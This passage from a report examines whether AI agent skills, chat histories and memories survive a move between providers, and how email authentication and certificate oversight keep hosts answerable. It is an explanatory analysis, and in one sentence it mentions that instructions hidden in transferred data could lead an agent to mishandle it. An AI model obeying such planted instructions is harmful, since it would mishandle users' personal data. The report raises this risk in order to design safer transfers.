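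*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Nine could read a SKILL.md file, eight supported MCP, and six looked for skills in the same standard folder. OpenCode, an open-source agent, searches the folder where Claude Code keeps its skills, so it can use skills installed for Claude Code without the user copying any files.

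The agents differ more in what they do with the file. Most load a skill's instructions only when the model picks it, but OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, loads its skills in full at the start. OpenClaw also hides a skill if the computer lacks a program the skill needs. In Claude Code, an author can make a skill appear only when the model opens certain files. An agent that ignored this setting would presumably offer the skill all the time. Barbaste and colleagues compared how the agents work but did not measure how well they carried out skills.

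### The SkVM study

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured whether skills still work after a move in *SkVM*. They first surveyed 118,000 skills from two download sites, then examined about 15,000 of the more popular ones. Roughly half of these explain how to use a particular tool, and three-quarters contain fragments of code, such as commands for the agent to run. A command works only if the new host has the program it calls, so many skills depend on more than the text in their folder.

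The researchers then ran 118 tasks, with and without a skill, using eight models in three harnesses: OpenCode, OpenClaw and BareAgent. They wrote BareAgent themselves, and it can only read files, write files and run commands.

Skills made the result worse on 15% of tasks. The share was 7% for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models tested, and 25% for the much smaller Qwen3-30B. On another 17%, the skill changed nothing, not counting tasks the model already did perfectly. On 87% of tasks, at least one of the eight models got no benefit from the skill.

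Chen and colleagues compared each skill with no skill, not with its performance at an earlier host, so the 15% is not a failure rate for moves. Their comparison of harnesses is closer to the shop's situation. For the three models and subset of tasks they show side by side, scores varied about as much between harnesses as between models. A customer who keeps the model but changes the software around it may therefore see as large a difference as one who changes the model.

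### How the same skill scored 100 and 0

In the most extreme case, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 in BareAgent and 0 in OpenCode on the same task, using the same skill for scheduling workdays. BareAgent adds very little text to the model's input, while OpenCode adds long documentation for its tools. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to this extra text, which they say led Gemini to misspell or incorrectly format one label in its structured output. As a result, the software that received the output could not read any of it.

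We can infer little from the zero about whether Gemini could work out a schedule. It may have got every working day right. But that wouldn't help a business that connects an agent to other software. The shop's agent could correctly decide to refund £32 and still fail if it wrote the amount under a label that the payment software did not recognise.

A weak model can also misapply a skill that a strong one follows easily. A skill for making slides recommended PptxGenJS, a library that programmers call from their own code. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 100 with it. Devstral Small, running in OpenCode, repeatedly tried to run the library as a command-line program, which could not work. Without the skill, Devstral Small used another library and scored 95.

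Missing software can also make skills fail or cost more to run. When the researchers removed a library that a skill needed, two Qwen models succeeded in only 33% to 67% of runs and produced two to four times as much text as they tried workarounds that failed. Opus 4.6 still succeeded every time by working out what was missing and installing it. But it produced 56% to 69% more text, so a customer using a strong model might notice the problem only through a higher bill.

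### Adapting a skill to its new host

Chen and colleagues built a system, also called SkVM, that treats a skill like source code and rewrites it for each combination of model and harness. It works in five steps:

1. It tests the model in its harness on 26 basic abilities, such as running commands or following a procedure, at several levels of difficulty.
2. It works out which abilities the skill requires, and at what level.
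3. Where the model falls short, it makes the instructions more explicit or finds another way to do the job. One model could not work out shortened file locations, for example, so the system wrote them out in full.
4. It writes a script that checks for missing software and installs it.
5. If the skill keeps failing in use, it revises the skill again, and returns to the earlier version if the revision does worse.

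The adapted skills made results worse on 4.5% of tasks, compared with 15% for the originals. The gap between OpenCode and OpenClaw shrank from as much as 13 points to at most 5. Weaker models gained the most. Testing a model's abilities cost under ten cents and took about half an hour or less for each of the two small models whose costs the researchers report.

Much of what a skill loses in a move therefore seems repairable. But the researchers tested their own system, relied partly on a language model to score the results, and modified the harnesses to load the adapted skills. The shop could rewrite its returns skill for a closed product, but only the host could add the part that detects and responds to failures.

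Automatic adaptation would also complicate accountability. The shop would have one returns procedure in its own folder and a different version at each host. If a refund went wrong, the shop would need to know which version the agent had followed, and it could find out only if the host had kept them all.

### What other studies tested

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found larger and more consistent benefits. It tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, from financial analysis to cybersecurity. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Skills worsened results on only 13 of the 87 tasks.

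The results are probably better partly because the researchers chose the skills and tasks carefully. People reviewed each submission, and the researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. That makes sense for a benchmark of how skills help, but it removes many of the cases in which a skill is useless. Skills that a customer downloads from a public site haven't been screened this way.

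Li and colleagues describe skills as portable across models because they are files and not part of a model's weights. This makes the format portable, but in their own tests the same skills helped some combinations six times as much as others.

Companies that publish skills do not always test them on more than one host. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 163 research skills, whose documentation offers them to users of six agent products. The headers of 25 skills contain settings for a particular host. Another host may use, ignore or reject these settings, and a failed check in one of them can hide the skill from the agent. The library's makers write that portability between hosts is "intended, not tested", and that claiming compatibility would require testing each skill on each host.

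The study closest to the bicycle shop is Airbnb's *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (Bako, Min and colleagues, 2026), which describes a skill that reads a customer's case, searches the company's policies and drafts guidance for support staff. A language model compared this guidance with what experienced staff had approved in 132 real cases, and judged the two equivalent 99.2% of the time. The policy passages the skill quoted were enough to reconstruct the right procedure in 83.3% of cases.

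Bako and colleagues write that the skill runs unchanged on any capable harness, but they tested it only with Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. They did replace one component, the search tool that finds policy articles. Their results show that the skill works well where its makers built it, which a customer would want to know before copying it, but not whether it still works after a move.

The Airbnb skill includes a script that should still work after a move. It checks every quotation against the original article and rejects the agent's answer if the words do not match. Because the check is code, the model cannot ignore it. The shop could write a similar script that refuses any refund above £50 without approval. That script would work only if the agent had no other way to reach the refund tool, and the new host would decide whether it did.

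### A measure of what survives

A simple measure of functional portability is retention:

retention = score at the new host ÷ score at the old host

If the old supplier's agent handled 90 of 100 returns correctly and the new one handles 81 of the same 100, retention is 90%. *SkillAdam* (2026) uses this measure for moves between models, and it is easy to apply to moves between harnesses too.

Li and colleagues tested three models, each in its maker's own harness and in OpenHands, an open-source harness. In the table, each pair of results counts as a move to OpenHands. The last column is the number of points that skills added in OpenHands divided by the number they added in the original harness.

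| Model and old harness | Pass rate with skills, old → new | Retention with skills | Retention without skills | Share of the skills' benefit that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 61.2% → 53.1% | 87% | 98% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 60.8% → 52.8% | 87% | 94% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 66.5% → 67.3% | 101% | 110% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 lost nothing overall, and the other two lost about an eighth of their performance. But skills helped all three models less in OpenHands, by four to seven points. Without skills, Opus 4.7 did almost as well in OpenHands as in Claude Code, so most of its loss came from benefiting less from the skills. This is plausible because the harness finds the skills and presents them to the model. Li and colleagues observed agents in some harnesses acknowledging a skill and then not using it.

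Three pairs are too few to support a general rule, and all three moves are away from the model maker's own software. An eight-point difference is also only about seven of the 87 tasks.

The same data are more encouraging about a complete change of supplier. For a customer who moves from Claude Code with Opus 4.7 to OpenHands with GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, retention is 76% without skills and 95% with them. The skills make up for most of the difference between the two systems, which is what supporters of open formats hope for. But GLM 5.1 gained more from skills than any other model in the study. If the customer moved to the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite instead, retention would be 37% without skills and 33% with them.

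Retention can mislead when the new host has a different model, so a customer also needs to know how well the new host does without the skill. *SkillAdam* reports results for skills refined with GPT-5.5 and moved unchanged to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Average retention was 76% for skills from one refinement method and 81% for those from another, with individual tests ranging from 42% to 99%. On a test of household tasks, a skill with 76% retention lowered the small model's score from 73.1% to 66.4%. On a mathematics test, a skill with only 49% retention more than doubled the small model's score, from 14.7% to 33.1%.

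Other studies compare using a moved skill with using none. In *Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent* (2026), sets of skills moved between the coding agents Pi and Claude Code beat having no skills by 3.1 to 7.3 points in all four tests. *SkillGen* (2026) made 120 comparisons in which one model used a skill that another had produced. The skill raised the score by more than five points in 42% of them and lowered it in 30%. In *OpenSkill* (2026), four weaker models used skills that Opus 4.6 had written by three different methods, and they did worse with the skills from one method than with no skills. AI systems wrote the skills in all three studies, so the rates may differ for a procedure written by a shop owner.

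### Do stronger models narrow the gap?

Stronger models seem better at using instructions written for another model. *Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution* (2026) compared three models that used each other's skills and found that the strongest generally benefited most. In *WikiSkill* (2026), a small Qwen model developed skills for answering questions about office documents. With these skills, a larger Qwen model's score rose from 42.1% to 52.9%, but the small model's own score fell from 30.2% to 28.5%.

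Weaker models also seem to depend more on their harness, according to Harness-Bench, a benchmark summarised in *Finding the Right Fit* (2026). This fits the SkVM results, where Opus 4.6 could install missing software by itself and the weaker models often failed.

But strong models are also affected. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the best models in SkillsBench, both lost eight points in OpenHands. *OS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make software written for one operating system run on another, found large differences between harnesses even without skills. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 10 Linux tasks in one harness and 21 in another, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved between 18 and 24. No harness was best for every model, so a customer cannot avoid the problem by choosing one harness for all of them.

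Some of these differences are probably chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and then repeated the runs. Changing the harness altered about as many results as repeating the run. Where they could put a limit on the difference between two harnesses, that limit was 2 to 5 points. But OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

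Liu and Han mostly tested agents on coding and did not measure how well skills transfer, so their result does not contradict the SkillsBench figures. It does mean that a small drop after a move may go away when someone reruns the test. Stronger models will probably make complete failures rarer, but there is less reason to expect the smaller losses to disappear.

Better models may also need fewer general skills, because they can already edit a spreadsheet or make slides. But however capable a model becomes, someone will still have to give it the shop's own policies, such as accepting returned wheels for thirty days.

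The evidence is also slightly old. The strongest models in the skill studies above include Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and their makers have since released better ones. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is testing eleven newer models, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, each in the same four harnesses. It points out that most earlier studies either paired each model with its maker's harness or used a single harness, so nobody could tell whether the model or the harness caused a difference. The runs were still in progress in November, and the benchmark so far has only four tasks, all from materials science and biology.

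### The cost of running the skill elsewhere

A skill can work just as well at a new host and still cost much more to run. AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the choice of harness changed pass rates by at most 8 points, but the number of tokens per solved task by up to 40 times. Liu and Han found smaller differences in token use, from under 10% to three or four times, depending on the model. If the shop's agent uses £100 of tokens a month, tripling its token use would add £200. The shop might then be unable to afford the move, even though the skill kept its functional portability.

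Checking a skill's file cannot predict whether the skill will still work after a move. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) describes a program with 385 rules for checking skills and similar files across six agent platforms. Such a program can find a badly written header, but it cannot determine whether a skill that handles refunds will give a customer the right one.

The shop would learn more by giving the new agent some past returns, with and without the skill, and comparing its decisions and costs with the old agent's. It would need a fair number of them. If the old agent was right 95% of the time and the new one 85%, then in twenty returns the old agent would make about one mistake and the new one about three, a difference that could easily be luck. In two hundred, they would make about ten and thirty. The shop probably has that many past returns, but most of the conversations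 are in its old host's chat history.

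## Can users take their chat history and memory with them?

The bicycle shop needs its old conversations to test a new agent on past returns. It would also like to transfer the memory that the old agent built from them. Most work on moving such data concerns individuals and their chatbots, so suppose the shop's owner also uses ChatGPT at home.

Three kinds of data build up in the owner's account. Transcripts record what the owner and ChatGPT wrote to each other. Requested memories are notes the owner asked ChatGPT to keep, such as one about a penicillin allergy. Inferences are conclusions the system drew on its own. If the owner asks about back pain one evening and about selling a small business the next, ChatGPT may conclude that the owner wants to retire, although the owner never wrote that.

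Inferences about the user are the hardest to export because they may not be stored in any file. The Social Science Research Council's *The Memory Walled Garden* (2025) reports that, at the time, ChatGPT started each chat by giving the model the user's saved notes and the user's side of roughly the last 20 to 40 conversations, which the model drew on as it answered. An inference made this way may not be saved after the reply, and a different model could infer something else from the same conversations.

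Some services store their conclusions about users, but each does so in its own way, and this accumulated context also makes customers reluctant to leave. *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026), by the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), a nonprofit that promotes data transfers, contrasts chat histories with the data that personalises an agent. DTI knows where services keep chat histories and can design a format for them. The personalisation data is richer, and it could sit in the harness, in a separate store or in several places at once.

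### What ChatGPT wrote down about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 ChatGPT users who had requested their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it for research. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of use. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others lived in Europe.

The researchers reconstructed the memories from the conversation logs. When ChatGPT updates its memory, it calls an internal tool, and the call leaves a message in the log. The researchers searched for these messages and found 2,050 memory entries belonging to 65 of the 80 people, along with the user's message that triggered each one.

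Users had explicitly asked for only 84 of the entries, about 4%. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "save", so they would have counted an entry as unprompted if the user had phrased the request differently. Even if they missed as many requests as they found, more than nine in ten entries would still have been unprompted.

About 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained the most protected kinds, such as health or religion. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT does not save sensitive information unless the user asks, yet its memory held health information about 35% of participants. About half of the entries described a state of mind, usually a wish or a goal. GPT-4o classified the entries, and its labels matched those of human annotators 93% of the time for states of mind but only 74% of the time for personal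 data, so the personal data shares are rough.

Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory appeared somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. They report this as 84% of memories being directly grounded in what users had said, which is a generous reading, partly because common words will raise the figure. On average, 47% of a memory's words appeared in the message that triggered it.

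In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history. It found that 77% of memories stated or paraphrased something the user had said, 14% were reasonable inferences, and 9% had weak or no support. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the person likes Nirvana. Some of the low ratings are too low because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded.

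If an export contained only transcripts, users would have to extract these notes themselves, as the researchers did. A good export would list every note with its date, the conversation it came from, and whether the user had asked for it. The user could then delete a mistaken note about retirement before a new assistant used it to give pension advice. Even that list would leave out the conclusions ChatGPT draws only while answering, which the researchers' method could not detect.

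### What the main assistants export and import

According to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), most major chatbots let people download their conversations. Fewer let people import them. As of October 2026, Google and Meta accepted chat files from other services, and Claude accepted a written summary. ChatGPT was not listed among the services that accept imports. In 2025, OpenAI advised users to upload their old archive to an ordinary chat, which the Social Science Research Council called a "hacky workaround" because the model cannot read a long history all at once.

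MemoryPlugin, which makes tools for moving saved memories, tells ChatGPT users to copy theirs from the settings page, separately from their chat history (*Export your ChatGPT memories. Take them anywhere*). Claude's data export includes a memory file, according to MemoryPlugin's *See everything Claude remembers about you*.

| Assistant | What a user can take out | What a user can bring in |
|---|---|---|
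| ChatGPT | Chats as a download; saved memories by copying them or asking for a list | No dedicated import reported; a user can paste a summary or upload a file into a chat |
| Claude | Chats as a download, with a memory file; memories also by copying them | A pasted summary |
| Gemini | Chats, through Google's download service Takeout | A pasted summary, and an archive of chats |
| Meta AI | Unclear for memories | Chat files from other services |

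Users cannot always move their chat history between products, even within one company. When Meta turned the app for its camera glasses into the Meta AI app, it told users that their history in that app would not be available to the assistant in Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp.

### Moving a summary

To move from ChatGPT to Claude, the owner would follow the steps in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*:

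1. The owner copies a prompt that Anthropic wrote and pastes it into ChatGPT. It asks for every stored memory and anything learned from past conversations, in the owner's own words where possible.
2. ChatGPT writes a list, then states whether the list is complete.
3. The owner pastes the list into Claude's settings, after removing anything private.
4. Claude extracts what it considers key information and stores it as separate entries, which the owner can review.

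This takes a few minutes and needs no cooperation from OpenAI. It is also the only method here that can capture inferences that were never stored, because the prompt makes ChatGPT write out its conclusions. But the result depends on what one model writes down and what another keeps. ChatGPT may leave something out and still report that the list is complete, and the user has no independent record to check it against. The method also doesn't transfer the conversations behind each entry.

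Claude may also drop details unrelated to work, since Anthropic designed its memory for work topics. Anthropic describes the import as experimental and warns that it does not always succeed.

### Moving an archive

Google launched its import tools on 26 March 2026, as reported in MacRumors' *Google Launches Gemini Import Tool for Switching From ChatGPT* (2026), and was still promoting them in November. One of them takes a pasted summary, much like Claude's. For the full archive, Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* gives these steps:

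1. The owner requests an export in ChatGPT's settings and waits for a download link, which can take up to a day.
2. The owner uploads the ZIP file, of up to 5 GB, to Gemini.
3. The old chats appear in Gemini's list with a special icon. The owner can search them, continue them or delete them.

The archive preserves detail that a summary would probably omit. Google's *Make the switch* gives the example of a past conversation comparing hotels in Barcelona, which Gemini could use to plan days out near the hotel the user chose. However, only text transfers. According to Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini*, images and files created in the old app are excluded, as are project files. The archive also lacks any conclusions the old assistant drew but didn't store, so Gemini has to draw its own.

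A user who wants both the detail and the old assistant's conclusions has to use both imports. Each import is a snapshot, so if the user keeps using ChatGPT for some things, Gemini won't get anything new from it until the next upload. Importing chats may also let a second company, Google, train its models on years of the user's conversations.

The bicycle shop itself could not use the tool, because Google offers it only for personal accounts.

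### What Article 20 requires

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people a right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company, in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and to pass it to another company. They can also have the first company send it directly where technically feasible. The right applies to automated processing that relies on consent or a contract. Only individuals have this right, so it covers the shop's customers but not the shop itself.

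European regulators' 2017 guidelines interpret "provided" to include what a person typed and what a service observed about them, but not what the company inferred. The owner's transcripts and requested memories are therefore covered, but the conclusion about retirement is not. Article 15, the right of access that participants in the ChatGPT study used, is broader and can cover inferences, but a company can comply by supplying a copy that no other service can load.

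Downloads became common after the GDPR, but direct transfers have remained rare, according to *A turning point for AI portability* by the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI). One reason is that Article 20 binds only the sender. It doesn't require a company to accept the data or build a way to receive it, and two companies that have built no connection can each call a direct transfer infeasible. DTI doubts that technical feasibility could still be a plausible obstacle, given what AI can now do. *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, 2026) lists hard-to-use tools, incompatible systems, and a lack of trust between services as other obstacles.

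In April 2026, Google did not offer Gemini's import feature in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, so people there who had a legal right to portability could not use one of the best tools for it.

### A common format for conversations

DTI has tried to address the second of these barriers with a schema, or common format, for exported conversations. The schema covers messages, their context and metadata. It began with Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, which let users export their chats in a documented format as it turned towards business customers in August 2024. The Data Transfer Initiative's *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024) acknowledged that only one provider then had such a structured export and that nobody had a structured import.

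As with MCP, a common format would save each service from writing a separate adapter for every other one. But the Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* points out that AI services may not need one, since a model can often parse an unfamiliar format. Gemini's archive import supports that view, because it accepts the files that ChatGPT and Claude already produce.

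Even a model that can read any transcript cannot reliably recover facts the transcript omits. For example, if an exported note reads "wants to retire", the new assistant has no reliable way to determine whether the user wrote it or ChatGPT inferred it, unless the format labels the source. Such labels are probably a better reason for a common format than reducing the need for adapters between formats.

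In September 2026, two years after the work with Inflection, DTI described progress on AI portability as "inconsistent and very incomplete".

### Vetting the company that receives the data

The Data Transfer Initiative's (DTI) Data Trust Registry addresses the lack of trust between services. Before sending personal data to another company, each large platform runs its own checks that the recipient is real and careful. *Announcing DTI's Data Trust Registry* (2025) gives the example of a startup in India that helps large families share wedding photos. To reach albums on iCloud, Google, Amazon and Flickr, the startup could need a couple of years to pass nearly identical reviews, and one platform might approve it while another refused.

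With the registry, the startup applies once. Reviewers assess its identity, its jurisdiction, how it secures data, what it tells users, and how users authorise a transfer. For Trust Level 1, it must provide a privacy policy and details of the organisation and service, and use secure communication. Level 2, for more sensitive data, also requires an outside security audit, stronger authentication and continued protection of the data.

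This is an attempt to make leaving easier without giving up accountability. The sending platform knows who is receiving the data, and because the data passes through its own interface, it can cut off a recipient that turns out to be careless.

Other parts of accountability are weaker. A listing does not give users a record of what the recipient later did with their data. DTI cannot fine anyone, so its harshest penalty is presumably removal from the registry. Official backing could strengthen accountability. In June 2026 the British government consulted on a voluntary scheme for authorising data intermediaries, which might include a public register, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *Our regular regulatory roundup* (2026). The registry's vetting also covers only how a company handles data, not how its agents behave, so a host could reach Level 2 while automatically approving every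 refund over £50.

Use of the Data Trust Registry is growing from a small base. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) reported in April that the pilot had met its target, with well over ten companies joined (*DTI's Data Trust Registry is now post-pilot*, 2026). Meta, a founding member of DTI, uses the registry's ratings when it decides who can use its portability interfaces. Google has made a weaker commitment, saying that it is helping to shape the registry. The companies receiving data include Fabric and Koodos, which make tools for managing personal context, and Helmit, a German child-safety company at Level 2. Helmit lets parents import a child's social media data to a scanner on their own device, which alerts them only when it detects a threat such as grooming, so they do not read every message (described in October by Data Transfer Initiative, 2026).

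According to the Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability*, DTI is still working out how to extend the registry to transfers between AI services, and OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the users it has named. For now, when someone downloads a ZIP file from ChatGPT and uploads it to Gemini, neither company checks the other. The registry shows that vetting and portability can work together for social media data, but the usual ways of moving AI chats bypass it.

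### Intimate data and other people

The readability that makes an archive useful also makes it dangerous. Tech and Social Cohesion, a newsletter with a background in peacebuilding, warns that a readable record of everything someone has told an AI could be a liability on a phone at a military checkpoint. Elsewhere, a thief or a jealous partner could read it. With most import tools, a user who wants to transfer conversations about a job search must also transfer those about a health scare, or go through the conversations one at a time.

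The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit, built an open-source tool called Selective Memory in 2026 to give users that choice. It reads an archive from ChatGPT or Claude and uses keywords and patterns to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. The user decides which to keep and what to black out, then downloads the edited file for the new service. The tool runs on the user's device, so no additional company sees the archive.

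The simple rules make the tool easy to inspect, but they will miss some sensitive information. A rule that matches the names of illnesses would not flag "the results came back and I haven't slept since". The tool's categories may also suit some countries better than others, since revealing someone's religion in a war zone can be more dangerous than revealing their bank balance. Users have to install Python and review conversations one by one, which few people will do with years of chats. CDT presents the tool as a demonstration meant to push AI companies to build selection into their own products.

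Automatic transfers would bring further risks. DTI is interested in whether an AI agent could copy data between two services through their MCP servers. It notes that the agent's provider might also see the data, and that instructions hidden in the data could lead the agent to mishandle it.

Other people are harder to protect, because they have no part in the transfer. If the owner has described an argument with a sister, Selective Memory lets the owner remove it, but nobody asks the sister. Under Article 20, the right to data portability must not harm the rights and freedoms of others, which gives a company some reason to refuse or redact an export. A company could overuse that reason to keep its customers.

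The objection is a good reason to avoid careless transfers, but not to oppose exports in general. The old host already has the argument with the sister, and the owner can already read and copy it. Moving it gives it to a second company with its own rules on training and retention, so it makes sense to let the owner leave it out of the export, to vet the recipient, and to delete the old copy. Deletion is difficult to verify, though. In *Memory Belongs to the User*, Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026) complain that users cannot prove a vendor has erased their memories, and propose an open standard for moving memories between vendors.

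### Keeping memory outside the assistant

Exports would matter less if the assistant did not hold the only copy of the memory. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) proposes a Human Context Protocol, which would keep memory in a layer that the user governs. Assistants would request parts of it, and the user could limit what each one received by role, purpose and consent. A health assistant might see the user's penicillin allergy but not their business plans. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Portable memory*, the protocol would also preserve a record of where each piece of information came from, which could show, for example, who first said that the user wanted to retire.

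The Social Science Research Council described a similar "memory bank" in 2025, in which ChatGPT and other assistants would read from and write to a shared store through MCP. It compared the memory bank to Dropbox, which keeps the same files available on every device. It argued that the technology already existed and that the obstacle was permission. None of the five memory servers it examined could use the conversations saved in the ChatGPT or Claude apps.

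Permission is still the main difficulty for the Stanford proposal. A company that profits from its assistant's memory has little reason to write its best conclusions about users into a store that competitors can read. Unless users keep the store on their own devices, someone also has to run it, and that operator would have more information about each user than any single assistant has now. An assistant must also read the memory to use it, and can then draw new conclusions and keep them on its maker's servers.

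## Does closed infrastructure keep someone answerable?

The servers that hold a user's conversations also hold the evidence of what an assistant or agent did. Supporters of closed infrastructure expect this to make the host answerable. Email and web certificates are good tests of that idea because both run on open standards, and in both, a few large companies have pushed thousands of others to behave more responsibly.

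### Forged email and the three checks against it

When one mail server passes a message to another over SMTP, it gives a return address in a command called MAIL FROM. The message also has a From line, which the reader sees. SMTP checks neither, and Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, notes that any server can put any domain name in these fields. A fraudster could therefore write to the bicycle shop's customers from the shop's own address and ask them to pay into a new bank account.

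Three later standards let the receiving server check, using records that a domain's owner publishes in the DNS, the public directory of Internet names, so the receiver and sender need no prior agreement.

| Standard | What the receiving server checks | What a fraudster can still do |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Whether the owner of the domain in MAIL FROM has authorised this server to send its mail | Put their own domain in MAIL FROM and the shop's in the From line |
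| DKIM | Whether the message has a valid signature from some domain | Sign with a domain of their own |
| DMARC | Whether SPF or DKIM passed for the same organisation's domain as the one in the From line | Register a similar-looking domain, or put the shop's name in front of an unrelated address |

A DKIM signer claims "some responsibility" for a message (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011, *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*), but need not be its apparent author. DMARC ties the check to the domain in the author's address. It also lets the shop publish a policy that asks receivers to quarantine mail that fails, reject it or take no action. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, stress that receivers don't have to follow the policy, and point out that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the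 name, not that the message is safe or welcome.

### What the 2024 rules changed

Most senders could ignore DMARC until February 2024, when Google and Yahoo made it a condition for bulk mail. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Anyone who does this once remains a bulk sender permanently. Their mail must pass both SPF and DKIM, at least one of the two must match the From line, and their domain must have a DMARC record. They also have to keep user-reported spam below 0.3% of their messages, and preferably below 0.1%. Gmail can delay mail that fails the identity checks, send it to spam or reject it, and it began enforcing the rules more strictly in November 2025.

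Before the 2024 rules, Google had a looser rule that required every message to have some form of authentication. That rule cut the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. After the 2024 rules, the number fell by 65%, with 265 billion fewer such messages that year, according to Google figures cited in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, published by Valimail, which sells email authentication. If both of those figures describe the same year, senders still sent about 143 billion unauthenticated messages.

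Fraud may not have fallen as much, because a fraudster can authenticate their own domain. Wen (2024), a product director at Google, reported in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that Gmail users saw 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Wen credited new security features, mainly AI filters, and did not mention the sender rules.

Many domain owners did only the minimum the 2024 rules required. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin's study for the company Live Direct Marketing, uses daily DNS data to track the million most popular domains. In July 2026, 458,467 of them had a DMARC record, but only 46.9% of those, or about 215,000, fully enforced a policy of quarantining or rejecting mail that failed the check. Most of the others had a policy of taking no action. The 2024 rules produced a visible jump in the number of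 records, but Google accepts records with a no-action policy.

Suppose the bicycle shop did the same. A fraudster could send 200 fake invoices in its name, far too few to count as bulk mail. The invoices would fail DMARC, but the shop hasn't asked mail providers to block messages that fail, so its customers would depend on their providers' own filters.

### Did email need two giant providers?

Email has become much more concentrated as these checks have spread. In 2016, 44.6% of the popular domains that receive mail ran their own mail server, and by July 2026 only 22.4% did. Google now receives mail for 21.8% of these popular domains and Microsoft for 16.8%, a combined 38.6%. The next largest provider that Berezin names has 1.9%. An earlier paper, *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (2020), found about 24% of domains using Google or Microsoft. It also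 counted backup servers, so the real increase is probably somewhat larger than the difference between the two figures.

The checks do not need a large provider, since a family that runs its own mail server can look up the same DNS records as Gmail. But Google's size meant senders could not ignore its penalty, because Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users and a shop that cannot reach them loses business. DMARC joined the standards track of the Internet Engineering Task Force only on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). By then, Gmail had required it for more than two years.

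Governments can also impose penalties, and the US government got better results than Google. In 2017 it ordered its civilian agencies to adopt DMARC with the strictest policy, reject, within a year. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months and later passed 99%. The comparison favors the government, because it was ordering its own agencies and could not so easily order every small business to do the same. But it shows that accountability did not depend on concentration. Accountability required someone who could impose consequences, and on the open market that was whoever received the most mail.

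The drawback of using large providers for this is that senders must answer to Gmail, which is barely answerable to them. Nottingham observes that small mail operators have little recourse if a large one decides their mail is unwanted, and that the growing complexity of anti-spam measures is one reason people stop running their own servers. Sean Kamath, who runs a pair of servers for family, complained in a comment on Berezin's article that Google usually marks their mail as spam and that Microsoft's Hotmail reports that the servers are on a block list. Berezin replied that Microsoft has a form for such cases, which sometimes produces "silence or a canned reply".

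Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compare spam filtering with ad blockers, recommender systems and automated financial advice. They find that inboxes improved substantially while people lost the organised capacity to challenge how providers define spam. They concede that better filters could naturally explain much of this. Even so, a user with a clean inbox has little reason to campaign for a family whose mail never arrived, and the large providers' main industry forum on deliverability restricts who can take part.

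Email gives senders a portable identity, an advantage AI services so far lack. The shop is identified by its domain, so it can move from Google to Microsoft without changing its address. Its reputation moves too, because receivers can judge mail by domain. Kitterman considers this more accurate than judging the sending server, since domains change less often. A spammer who changes host keeps their bad reputation until they buy a new domain, and Google puts new domains on a faster enforcement timetable.

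### Who watches the certificate issuers

When a customer opens the shop's website, the browser must verify that the encryption key it receives belongs to the shop's domain and not to someone intercepting the connection. A certificate authority, or issuer, checks that the shop controls the domain and signs a certificate linking the domain to the key. The browser accepts the certificate if the issuer is on its list of trusted authorities. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla maintain the main lists.

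Normally any issuer on the list can certify any domain, so one careless issuer endangers every website. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, created a certificate for google.com, and someone used it to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

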